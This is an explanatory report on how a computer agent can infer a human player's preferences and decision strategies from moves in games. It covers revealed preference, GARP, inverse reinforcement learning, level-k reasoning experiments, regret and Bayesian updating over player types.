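# Learning a player's preferences and decision strategies from consistent play

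## Background: games, preferences and strategies

Inferring preferences from play means using a person's moves in a game to work out what they want and how they decide. The observer is a computer agent, a program that usually plays in the same game and sees nothing of the human player except their moves. Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1938 as revealed preference. Computer scientists, who began studying it around 2000, call it inverse reinforcement learning when they observe a single agent and inverse game theory when several players interact. Most methods depend on a consistency assumption, which is that all of a player's moves come from one stable set of preferences and one stable way of deciding.

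### The parts of a game

A *game*, in the technical sense, is a situation in which the result for each participant depends on what the others do. Chess is the standard example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, which also lists elections, wage bargaining and the arms race. The article opens with the stag hunt, which is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which one person can catch alone. A hunter values a share in the stag at 2, a hare at 1 and catching nothing at 0.

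A *move* is one choice at one point in the game, such as going for the hare. A *history* is the record of the moves so far. In chess, "king's pawn forward two, king's pawn forward two, knight out" is a history of three moves. The hunters choose only once and at the same time, so they have no history.

A *payoff* is what a player receives under the rules, such as points, money or a win. Game theorists often use the same word for how much the player values the result. To avoid confusion, this report calls that valuation a *utility function*. It assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. If no chance is involved, only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 99 and 1 describe the hunter's preferences as well as 2, 1 and 0 do. Once a player has to weigh risks, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too, and only the zero point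 and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Even then, the numbers can't be compared between people, so two hunters who both assign 2 to an outcome may not be equally pleased with it.

A *belief* is the probability a player assigns to something they cannot see, such as the other player's move. Suppose a hunter thinks their partner will stay with the stag with probability 0.8. Hunting the stag is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, against 1 for the hare. The *best response* to a belief is the move with the highest expected utility, which here is the stag. At a probability of 0.4, the stag is worth only 0.8, and the hare becomes the best response. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. Both hunters going for the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both going for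 hares.

Hunting a hare therefore does not show that a hunter prefers hares. The hunter may have wanted the stag but doubted that the partner would help hunt it.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation (game theorists call it a strategy). In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move a third of the time is a complete policy. A *decision strategy* is the way a player gets from preferences and beliefs to a move. Two chess players may both want to win, but if one looks one move ahead and the other looks five, they have different decision strategies, and their policies will differ as a result.

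### Points on the screen and what the player wants

A father playing draughts with his six-year-old daughter leaves a piece where she can take it. The move is a blunder if judged by the score, but it is a good move under his utility function, which ranks her delight above his win. A program that equated his preferences with the score would infer that he plays draughts badly, and would underestimate how well he plays against an adult.

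In principle, game theory can account for anything a player cares about. The outcome of a game can be money, but it can also be feeling guilty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and only the player's evaluation of it counts. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes it as a long-standing rule of the field that payoffs should already include everything that may motivate the players. In practice, it is difficult to find out what those payoffs are. Experimenters explain the rules to their subjects carefully, but as Weibull (2000) observed in *Testing game theory*, they mostly just postulate the subjects' preferences, and in the early literature they postulated that people care only about their own material gains. When subjects then failed to play the predicted equilibrium, the experiment showed that at least one of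 its hypotheses about preferences, rationality and knowledge was false, but not which one. Weibull therefore thought it premature to conclude that people violate game theory.

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, tried to learn the missing numbers from play. Their subjects needed coloured tiles to cross a small board. Reaching the goal paid 100 points, each leftover tile paid 5, each square short of the goal cost 10, and a point was worth one cent in cash. One player proposed an exchange of tiles, the other accepted or refused, and the round was over. From 192 such rounds between people, the researchers fitted a utility function for the responder. It was a weighted sum of four quantities: the responder's own gain, the joint gain of both players, the responder's lead in the final scores, and the responder's lead in what each gained from the trade.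 A responder with utility *u* for a proposal accepted it with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)),

which is one half when the responder is indifferent and leaves room for slips everywhere else. The version they went on to use had two types of responder, and both types gave the joint gain the largest weight, ahead of their own.

The researchers then had a program make the proposal with the highest expected score under this model. Over 21 rounds with new subjects, it earned 2,880 points. Human proposers earned 2,440 on the same boards, and a program that played the Nash equilibrium for responders who care only about their own points earned 2,100. The sample is small, and the lead over the human proposers was significant only at the 10 percent level, so single rounds may be more informative than the totals. In one round, the responder would have had 150 points and the proposer 75 without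 a deal. The equilibrium program offered a trade that would have raised the responder to 155 and itself to 180, and the responder turned it down, at a cost of five cents. On the same board, another responder accepted a trade that gave each player 170. In a different round, a responder with 170 points agreed to drop to 150 so that the proposer could rise from 45 to 70. Responders who cared only about their own points would have accepted the equilibrium program's offer and refused to drop to 150. However, all the subjects thought they were facing a person, and people who know they are playing a program may well weigh its points differently.

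### The inference problem

The computer agent knows the rules, so it knows which moves were open to the player and how many points each would have brought. It also sees the history, but it has to infer the player's utility function, beliefs and decision strategy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a current formal statement of this problem for one person acting in an environment. A predictor watches a sequence of situations and actions, and after each step it makes a new estimate of the person's *reward function*, which is what a utility function is called when rewards arrive step by step. The predictor never sees the rewards, which the person observes as they arrive.

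A program could copy the player's policy instead of learning the preferences and strategies behind it. Copying works well while the situation stays the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains what goes wrong when it changes, using the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. A copied policy is a table of which action to take in each situation. A slight change in how the car responds, or a new kind of situation, can make the table useless, and the table contains no information about how to repair it. The driver's preferences about speed and safety still apply, so a program that has them can work out a new policy. Similarly, a program that copied how the father plays draughts would keep giving pieces away, whoever the opponent was.

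Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) qualify this argument in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated experts in artificial worlds with 20 situations and five actions. Each program learned from 100 demonstrations in worlds drawn from a set of ten, which differed from one another either evenly or unevenly. It then had to act in 1,000 new worlds, where the rewards were the same but actions had different effects. The table gives each program's shortfall against the expert in the worst of the new worlds, multiplied by 100.

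| What the program learned | Source of the demonstrations | Shortfall, evenly different worlds | Shortfall, unevenly different worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied policy, trained for robustness | several worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward function | one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward function | all ten worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward function | worlds the program picked | 2.86 | 12.63 |

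A reward function inferred from a single world did worse than simply copying the expert's behaviour. Behaviour in one world does not fully determine the reward function, and the program's guesses about the rest can be badly wrong in other worlds. Inferred preferences did better than copying once the program had seen the expert in several worlds, but they did clearly better in both columns only when the program could choose the worlds. This suggests that, for a computer agent that watches a person play, variety in the games matters as much as the number of moves.

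### From consumer choice to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson reasoned that a consumer who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. If the consumer's choices are consistent in the right way, they give a ranking. By the account that Lehtinen cites, Samuelson's 1938 paper tried to derive the theory of demand without mentioning anything unobservable, including preferences. Ten years later, Samuelson was using the same idea to reconstruct an individual's preferences from purchases, which is much closer to what a computer agent needs.

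Preferences are harder to infer from games than from shopping, because a shopper gets the basket they pick, while the outcome of a player's move also depends on someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neither player can choose between those two outcomes, so no move can express that preference. Lehtinen concludes, against the game theorist Ken Binmore, that the moves in a game cannot *define* the players' utilities in that game. This seems right, but an observer who adds assumptions about beliefs and reasoning can still treat the moves as evidence of those utilities.

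Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) begin the engineering history of the problem with Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked which objective a given control system is optimal for and answered the question for systems with one input. Russell (1998) proposed the learning version of the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* and suggested, among other uses, modelling human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) then published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave algorithms for Markov decision processes, a standard formal model in which an agent's actions move it from one situation to the next and bring rewards. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

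Ng and Russell also encountered the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make any given observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose the reward function that most separated the observed policy from its alternatives. They also assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, an assumption that Gal and colleagues dropped when they allowed their responders to make mistakes.

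### The sharing game

The same difficulty arises in a game small enough to work through by hand. A human and a computer agent play four rounds. In each round the human picks Keep or Share, with the following payoffs.

| Move | Human's points | Computer's points | Bonus for the human afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, any round | 6 | 1 | none |
| Share, rounds 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Share, round 4 | 4 | 5 | none |

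The bonus does not reduce the computer's points. It has the same effect as a partner who repays every favour, except that a favour in the last round cannot be repaid. The computer collects points but makes no moves, so strictly speaking this is a decision problem for one person.

The human's utility is their own points, including bonuses, plus *w* times the computer's points, where the weight *w* measures how much the human cares about the computer's result. The human is selfish if *w* = 0, values the computer's points as much as their own if *w* = 1, and is spiteful if *w* is negative. Because *w* multiplies points rather than satisfaction, it doesn't require comparing how satisfied the two players are.

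Always choosing Keep gives the human 24 points and the computer 4, while always choosing Share gives them 28 and 20. The human can score at most 30, by choosing Share three times and then Keep, which leaves the computer with 16. A full policy specifies a choice for each of the 15 histories the human might face (one before round 1, two before round 2, four before round 3 and eight before round 4). A single play of the game passes through only four of these histories, so the computer observes four of the policy's choices and has to guess the other eleven.

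Suppose the human picks Share in round 1. The human may be generous and consider only the current round's points. With *w* = 1, Share is then worth 4 + 5 = 9 and Keep is worth 6 + 1 = 7. Alternatively, the human may be selfish but plan ahead. With *w* = 0, the computer's points do not count but the bonus does, so Share is worth 4 + 4 = 8 and Keep is worth 6. Later rounds offer the same options whatever happens in round 1, so they do not affect either comparison.

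The generous player and the selfish one make the same move in round 1, although they want different things and reason differently. Sharing in round 1 is evidence against a player who is both selfish and short-sighted, for whom Share is worth 4 and Keep 6, but such a player could have shared by mistake. How much weight the computer should give each possibility depends partly on the probabilities it assigned before the first move. If neither makes a mistake, the generous player and the selfish one will also make the same moves in rounds 2 and 3. In round 4 the bonus is gone, so the selfish player takes the 6 points, while the generous one shares again.

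## What it means for a player to behave consistently

The selfish player who plans ahead switches to Keep in round 4 of the sharing game, but keeps the same preferences and decision strategy. This player is consistent in one sense, but researchers use the word for at least four different requirements.

| Requirement | What the player has to do | What an observer can then infer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences | Never rank options in a circle | Some utility function fits all the choices seen so far |
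| Stability | Keep the same preferences and decision strategy in every round | Earlier moves are evidence about later ones |
| Independent errors | Get from preferences to moves by one fixed rule, with each slip unrelated to the others | Every further move is fresh evidence, and slips average out |
| Hannan consistency | Do about as well in the long run as the best single move would have done | The player's utility function is not one that makes some fixed move much better than the actual play |

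A player can be consistent in one of these ways but not another. There is fairly good evidence that people have coherent preferences, but poor evidence that they have stable decision strategies.

### Coherent preferences

Suppose a player twice splits ten tokens with another person, at different rates. The first time, each token is worth 1 point to the player if kept and 2 points to the other person if given. The player keeps eight tokens and gives two, so the player gets 8 points and the other person gets 4. The second time, each token is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if given. The player keeps two tokens and gives eight, so the player gets 4 points and the other person gets 8.

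| Value of a token | Cost of "8 for me, 4 for you" | Cost of "4 for me, 8 for you" | The player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kept, 2 given | 10 tokens | 8 tokens | 8 for me, 4 for you |
| 2 kept, 1 given | 8 tokens | 10 tokens | 4 for me, 8 for you |

In both divisions, the player turned down a result that would have left two tokens over. In the first, they could have taken 4 and 8, kept the two spare tokens, and ended with 6 and 8. They chose 8 and 4 instead, which shows that they prefer it to 6 and 8. If they want more points for themselves, they must also prefer 8 and 4 to 4 and 8. By the same reasoning, the second division shows that they prefer 4 and 8 to 8 and 4. No utility function that rises with the player's own points fits both choices, whether the player is generous, selfish or spiteful.

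A player can give more tokens when each one is worth less and still be consistent. For example, a player who always wants equal points would give about 3.3 tokens in the first division and 6.7 in the second, leaving both people with about 6.7 points each time.

Economists say that a choice reveals a preference for A over B if the player chose A when B was affordable. If one choice reveals a preference for A over B and another reveals a preference for B over C, together they reveal a preference for A over C through a chain. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) requires that a player whose choices reveal a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, never choose B when A would have cost less. The token player violates GARP with two choices, but a violation can involve a chain of any length.

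The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right condition. By Afriat's theorem, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) set it out in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, some continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits a finite set of such choices if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. There is also a practical way to look for the function. Write xᵢ for the result of choice *i* and pⱼ·xᵢ for what that result would have cost in situation *j*. The task is to find a utility uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ for every choice such that, for every pair,

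uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ (pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ).

For the token player, the cost difference is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. The inequalities then require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂, so each result would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. When the inequalities have a solution, it gives a utility function that fits the player's choices. There are usually many solutions, so we can tell from coherent choices that the player could have such a function, but not which one.

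Real players make mistakes, and a yes-or-no test treats a small mistake like a large one. Afriat therefore proposed what economists now call the *critical cost efficiency index*. It is the largest fraction *e* for which some utility function ranks every chosen result at least as high as everything that cost no more than *e* times the budget. A perfectly coherent player scores 1, while the token player scores 0.8 because the contradiction disappears once the observer compares each choice only with results that cost less than eight of the ten tokens.

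Economists disagree about what an index of 0.8 means. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives the usual reading, that a subject with this score wastes up to 20 percent of each budget. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects that waste only makes sense relative to a goal the person could have reached for less money, and no utility function can supply that goal if the person's choices are incoherent. The index also doesn't reliably measure how much the person could have saved by buying the same goods at the right times. The token player could have obtained both results for 16 tokens instead of 20, which matches the index, but Echenique gives a case in which the index is also 0.8 and the saving is 35 percent. Echenique prefers Afriat's own, more modest wording about cost efficiency. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*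 (2024) defends that wording and argues that inefficiency makes as much sense for a consumer as for a firm that spends too much on its output. The modest reading seems enough for an observer, since the index then measures how far a utility function can account for the choices.

### How coherent people are

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran an experiment of this kind with 176 economics students. In each of eight problems, or eleven in the last session, the students divided 40 to 100 tokens between themselves and another, anonymous subject. A token was worth 1 to 4 points, and a point was worth ten cents. The experimenters picked one problem at random and paid both subjects according to the student's division. The recipient made no choice that could affect the result, so the students, like the human in the sharing game, did not need to guess anyone else's moves.

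Eighteen students violated at least one axiom of revealed preference, but for 14 of them a tiny change in the choices would have removed every violation of GARP. Only three scored below the researchers' threshold of 0.95 on the index, and the lowest score was 0.83. To check whether the problems were too easy to fail, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 players who chose at random. With eight problems, 78.1 percent of these players violated the axioms, and with eleven problems 94.7 percent did, so the students' consistency was not just a result of easy problems.

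For 43 percent of the students, a very simple utility function fitted the choices exactly.

| What the student did | Utility function | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | own points | 22.7% |
| Always made the points equal | the smaller of the two totals | 14.2% |
| Gave each token to whoever got more from it | own points + other's points | 6.2% |

The sharing game's formula, with its single weight *w*, describes the students who kept everything (*w* = 0) and those who maximised the total (*w* = 1), but no value of *w* describes the equalisers. A computer agent that searched only for *w* would misread about one student in seven, however consistently they played.

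Coherent preferences can also be unkind. In the last session, 34 students also faced fixed divisions of tokens between themselves and another person, and chose only how many cents every token would be worth, from 0 to 10. Eight chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the other person had more tokens, which reduced their own earnings as well as the other person's. Four of those eight still had coherent preferences according to a modified version of the test.

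People have been much less consistent when choosing among other goods. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which subjects chose among eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, and 95 percent violated GARP. In a similar study by Aurelio Mattei, between 30 and 50 percent did. The gap is large even when these figures are compared, as they should be, with all 18 students who violated an axiom rather than the three who did so badly. Dividing money between two people is probably easier than balancing eight goods.

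Chen and colleagues tested whether people who are coherent in one setting are also coherent in another. They took 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases from supermarket records. In an experiment, 1,055 of the shoppers made 22 decisions about how to split tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Their coherence in the supermarket did not correlate with their coherence in the experiment on any of four indices. In a further experiment with 302 people, coherence correlated moderately across tasks about risk, sharing and food, and most strongly between risk and sharing. The results may differ partly because the supermarket choices were more random and depended on seasons, discounts and the time of day. Still, a computer agent that finds a person coherent in one game has only moderate grounds to expect the same in another game, and hardly any to expect it outside games.

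The index can also help an observer choose a formula. *Ever since Ellsberg* computes it repeatedly for the same person, using narrower and narrower families of utility functions, and treats each drop as a measure of how much the added restriction worsens the fit. In the token experiment, this method would give the equalisers a score of 1 for utility functions in general and a lower score for the family with a single weight *w*. The observer could conclude from the drop that the formula was wrong and the player was consistent.

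### Stable preferences

GARP is a condition on choices the observer has already seen. To predict the next choice, a computer agent needs the player's preferences to stay the same. The efficiency index is a poor guide to whether they will. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8 because the index depends on how bad the worst contradictions are, not how often they occur.

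Another index, by Houtman and Maks, is the largest share of a person's choices that together satisfy GARP. With Echenique's numbers, Alice would score 0.9 and Bob 0.5. This index is closer to what a computer agent needs, since a prediction based on Alice's usual preferences will be right most of the time. For Bob, the agent would have to detect the alternation, which belongs to his decision strategy rather than to either set of preferences.

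People's preferences about sharing may not be stable across settings. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, students gave away 23 percent on average when a token was worth the same to both people, close to the 22 to 23 percent in an earlier experiment with the same kind of division. But average giving was only 9.2 and 15 percent in two studies they mention that used a "double blind" procedure. Andreoni and Miller expect preferences to shift with the rules, the degree of anonymity and the way the experimenter describes the decision. In a brief review of the wider literature, Chen and colleagues report moderate or weak correlations across settings for social preferences and for attitudes to waiting. Attitudes to risk also vary between areas such as money, health and recreation.

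A fall in generosity within one game is harder to interpret. Andreoni and Miller find that when groups play several rounds of a game in which each member can pay into a common fund, members contribute less in the last round than in the first. The players may have become less generous, learned how the game works, or stopped contributing because no later round was left in which others could respond. The same three explanations apply when a player shares three times and then keeps in round 4 of the sharing game. Assuming that preferences are stable rules out only the explanation that the player became less generous.

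### Stable depth of reasoning

Stability also applies to the decision strategy. Its best-studied part is *depth of reasoning*, the number of steps a player takes to predict what the opponent will do. In the usual model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent, typically at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If a person's level were a fixed trait, a computer agent could measure it in one game and use it in the next.

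*On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested this with 116 students and two families of games. In one of its "undercutting" games, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. The number 4 beats 5, 6 and 7, while 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 2. A level-1 player picks 4, because it is the best choice against a random opponent. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1.

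The other family consisted of guessing games. In one, a player guesses between 100 and 500 and earns most by guessing 0.7 times the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's guess. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 600 on average and therefore guesses 420. A level-2 player expects the opponent to reason the same way, assuming an average guess of 300 and guessing 390, and therefore guesses 273.

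The students played four undercutting games and six guessing games without learning any results along the way. The researchers then calculated how often a student's level in one game matched their level in another, and how often the two would match if levels were drawn at random.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Between guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
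| From undercutting games to guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in the undercutting games therefore helped predict their play in other undercutting games but not in guessing games. When one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, their order reversed in the guessing games slightly more often than it held.

Measurement error may explain some of this. Only about 14 percent of the guesses exactly matched a prediction of the model, so in most cases the researchers had to assign the nearest level using a model of errors. In an earlier study of such guessing games, 48.9 percent of guesses matched, but its subjects had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that people have several rules of thumb for games, and that the way a game is presented affects which one they use. On that view, people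 use level-based reasoning in some games and may not have a level in others.

Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, found that players were inconsistent even between nearly identical games, using a design that did not depend on a model of errors. One of their games was the traveler's dilemma. Both players claim an amount from 110 to 200, and both receive the lower of the two claims. The lower claimant also gets a bonus, and the higher claimant pays a penalty. Each player has their own bonus and penalty size, either 20 or 80. A level-1 player expects a random claim from the opponent, so their best claim depends on the size of their own penalty. A level-2 player wants to claim 10 less than the opponent whatever their own penalty is, but has to consider how the *opponent's* penalty will affect the opponent's claim. A player with a fixed level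 should therefore react to changes in only one of the two penalties.

Cooper and colleagues had 224 students play four versions each of the traveler's dilemma and four other games. Three of the five games, including the dilemma, allowed this test. In any one of the three, only about a fifth of the students behaved as a fixed level required, and only one student did so in all three. Fatigue and confusion are unlikely explanations, since the students rarely chose plainly inferior moves even in the last games of the session, and those with higher scores on a reasoning test were no more consistent. However, the model worked well for the group as a whole. When it was fitted to four of the games, it predicted the distribution of choices in the fifth. A program that faces many opponents can use such a distribution, but it would learn much less about a single opponent from that person's level in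 an earlier game.

*Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) offers an explanation that is more encouraging for a computer agent. A person who can reason four steps ahead will sensibly take only two if they expect the opponent to take one. The level an observer sees is therefore a lower bound on the person's ability, and it changes whenever the person's opinion of the opponent changes. To hold that opinion fixed, the researchers told subjects they were playing against fully rational computers. About 38 percent of the subjects then had the same level in two very different kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than random levels would produce. When subjects played against recorded human choices instead, the share was not significantly above chance.

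The 6-point advantage is small, and most people changed level even against the computers. But the result suggests that some of the instability comes from players' beliefs about their opponents rather than their reasoning ability. If so, a computer agent that tells a person how it chooses its moves might get steadier play from them and learn more from it.

### Independent errors

All players make mistakes, so an observer needs a rule that connects preferences to moves and allows for error. The acceptance formula of Gal and colleagues is one such rule. The most common is the logit choice rule, in which the probability of a move rises exponentially with its value to the player. Most methods assume not only a form for the rule but also that the rule stays fixed and that mistakes are independent, so an error in round 1 makes an error in round 2 neither more nor less likely.

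The strength of the evidence from repeated moves depends largely on whether the player's mistakes are independent. Suppose the human in the sharing game is either generous and means to share, or selfish and short-sighted and means to keep. Both make the wrong move with probability 0.1. The human shares in each of the first three rounds. If mistakes are independent, a generous player would do this with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a selfish one with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the moves favour generosity by 729 to 1. Suppose instead that one player in ten has confused the two buttons and presses the wrong one every time, and the others never do. The probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, so the three moves favour generosity by only 9 to 1, the same as the first move alone.

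Errors of this second kind seem to be common. Cooper and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for random slips, players with a fixed level, and two kinds of player who vary their level. It assigned 43 percent of the students to a type that draws a new level for every game, and 46 percent to a type that draws a new level for each *class* of games and keeps it for all four versions. For the second group, four moves in the traveler's dilemma come from a single draw, so an observer who counted them as four independent pieces of evidence about the person would be overconfident. When the researchers allowed only fixed levels, the model fitted the variation as slips, and its estimate of the random error rose sharply.

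In Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiments with shoppers, coherence also depended partly on learning over successive decisions and partly on whether people followed simple rules of thumb. With learning, errors become less frequent over time, while a rule of thumb produces the same error whenever it applies. Neither pattern fits a model in which a player follows a fixed rule and makes independent errors.

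### Hannan consistency

A different approach is to judge a player by results over many rounds and to ignore how they chose each move. The measure is *regret*, which compares what the player got with what the best single move would have brought, if the player had made it in every round and the partner had played exactly as before. With aₜ for the player's move in round *t*, bₜ for the partner's move and *u* for the player's utility function, the regret after *T* rounds is

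R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all *T* rounds and the maximum over all moves *a*. A player is *Hannan consistent*, after the statistician James Hannan, if the average regret R(T)/T shrinks to zero or below as play continues, whatever the partner does. For games of limited length, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, use a version with a tolerance: after *T* rounds, the average regret must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, against any partner.

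A player can meet this requirement while still learning and changing moves. Suppose that the partner in the stag hunt goes for the stag every time. A hunter who doesn't trust the partner at first takes hares for ten rounds, then hunts the stag in every later round. Hunting the stag from the start would have brought 2 instead of 1 in each of those ten rounds, so the total regret reaches 10 and stays there. The average regret falls from 1 after ten rounds to 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000, whereas it would stay at 1 if the hunter kept taking hares.

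Players can achieve this without knowing anything about the partner in advance. One method, *multiplicative weights*, starts by choosing at random and gradually shifts probability towards the moves that would have earned more so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are *N* moves to choose from, its expected regret after *T* rounds is at most √((T/2) ln N). With two moves, the bound is about 5.9 after 100 rounds (0.059 per round) and 59 after 10,000 rounds (0.0059 per round).

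A player who plays sensibly may not be Hannan consistent. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Loftin and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two selfish players who cooperate for 100 rounds, each because the other would retaliate, earn 200 apiece. But each has a regret of 100, because defecting every round would have earned 300 if the partner had kept cooperating. The regret calculation leaves out retaliation because it holds the partner's moves fixed. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which neither player has positive regret, and both earn less from it than from mutual cooperation.

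The amount of regret also depends on the utility function. If two cooperators each care as much about the other's points as about their own, every round of cooperation is worth 4 to each of them and defecting would have been worth 3, so neither has any regret. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller, people played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners and cooperated about 20 percent of the time. If they cared only about money, they made a mistake each time they cooperated. However, the preferences estimated from the token experiment predicted that between 6.25 and 22.4 percent would cooperate, because students who wanted the largest combined payoff preferred cooperating. An observer who doesn't know a player's utility function therefore can't calculate the player's regret, but can assume that it is low and ask which utility functions would make it so.

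It is less clear whether people are Hannan consistent than whether they satisfy GARP. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) consider it unlikely that most people use anything like a no-regret method, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. They think it more realistic that people keep a rough count of the partner's past moves and make the best response to it, which game theorists call *fictitious play*. This works well against a partner with fixed habits but can do badly against one who changes. Suppose the player has to guess heads or tails, and the partner alternates, starting with heads. After every odd round, heads is ahead in the count, so the player guesses heads next and is wrong. After every even round, the count is level and the player guesses at random. The player is therefore right a quarter of the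 time, while guessing heads throughout would have been right half the time, so the average regret stays near one quarter.

For such players, Loftin and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which compares the player's earnings with what fictitious play would have earned instead of with what the best single move would have earned. Every Hannan-consistent player meets this standard, and so does a person who counts the partner's past moves and responds to the counts. It is probably the safer assumption for an observer of human players, but it supports weaker conclusions, because a person who plays badly against an alternating partner may have been responding to those counts.

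### Repeated moves and repeated mistakes

The selfish planner in the sharing game and the hunter who learns to trust both change their moves without being inconsistent. Repeating a move does not guarantee consistency. A player who always takes the first option on the screen will choose A over B, then B over A if someone reverses the list, and these choices violate GARP. The hunter who takes hares forever has coherent preferences but is not Hannan consistent.

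A player can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose a selfish player of the sharing game has overlooked the bonus and keeps in every round. The choices all follow from one stable utility function and one stable way of deciding, but they earn 24 points when 30 were possible. Now suppose a computer agent assumes that the player knows the rules and plans ahead. For such a player, Keep is worth 6 + *w* in rounds 1 to 3 and Share is worth 8 + 5*w*, so Keep is better only if *w* is below −0.5. The agent would conclude that the player is willing to lose points to hurt it, when the player is actually indifferent to the agent's points.

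In this case the agent could tell from the player's regret that something was wrong. Sharing in every round would have earned a selfish player 28 points, so keeping has a regret of 4 per game, and the average never shrinks if the player continues this way. But low regret does not rule out mistakes. A selfish player who believes that the bonus applies in all four rounds will share every time and earn 28. No single move repeated in every round earns more, so the regret is zero, even though the player missed 2 points by sharing in the last round and the agent cannot distinguish them from a generous player.

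## Updating beliefs about a player after each move

A computer agent that cannot tell a generous player from a mistaken one can still work out how probable each explanation is and revise the probabilities after every move. The usual method is Bayesian inference over a list of hypotheses. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, give a general version for programs that must play with unfamiliar players. Each hypothesis, which they call a *type*, pairs a utility function with a decision strategy.

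### The procedure

The agent begins with a list of types. An expert can write the list by hand, or a program can generate it from the rules of the game or extract it from records of earlier play. Each type has a *prior*, the probability that the agent assigns to it before the first move. After every move, the agent takes four steps:

1. For each type, calculate how probable the observed move was for a player of that type. This is the *likelihood*.
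2. Multiply each type's likelihood by its current probability.
3. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The results are the *posterior* probabilities, which serve as priors for the next move.
4. Predict the next move by averaging the types' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Suppose that one type of player shares with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and that the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type. When the player shares, the agent multiplies each type's starting probability by its probability of sharing, which gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing by their sum gives updated probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The probability of the player sharing again is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

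### From preferences to likelihoods

Step 1 needs a rule that turns a type's preferences into probabilities, usually the logit choice rule. Write U(a, s) for the value of move *a* in situation *s* to a player of type θ. The probability of the move is

P(a | s, θ) = e^(β·U(a, s)) / Σ_b e^(β·U(b, s)),

where the sum runs over all the moves *b* open to the player. The rationality parameter β determines how strongly the player favours better moves. At β = 0 all moves are equally likely, and at very high β the player almost always makes the best one. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the utilities, so moves alone cannot separate the two.

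With two moves, only the difference in value matters. If Share is worth *d* more than Keep, the rule becomes

P(Share) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·d)).

The acceptance formula of Gal and colleagues is this rule with β = 1. A player then chooses Share with probability 0.881 if it is worth 2 more to them than the alternative, and with probability 0.119 if it is worth 2 less.

The likelihood of a whole history is the product of the likelihoods of its moves:

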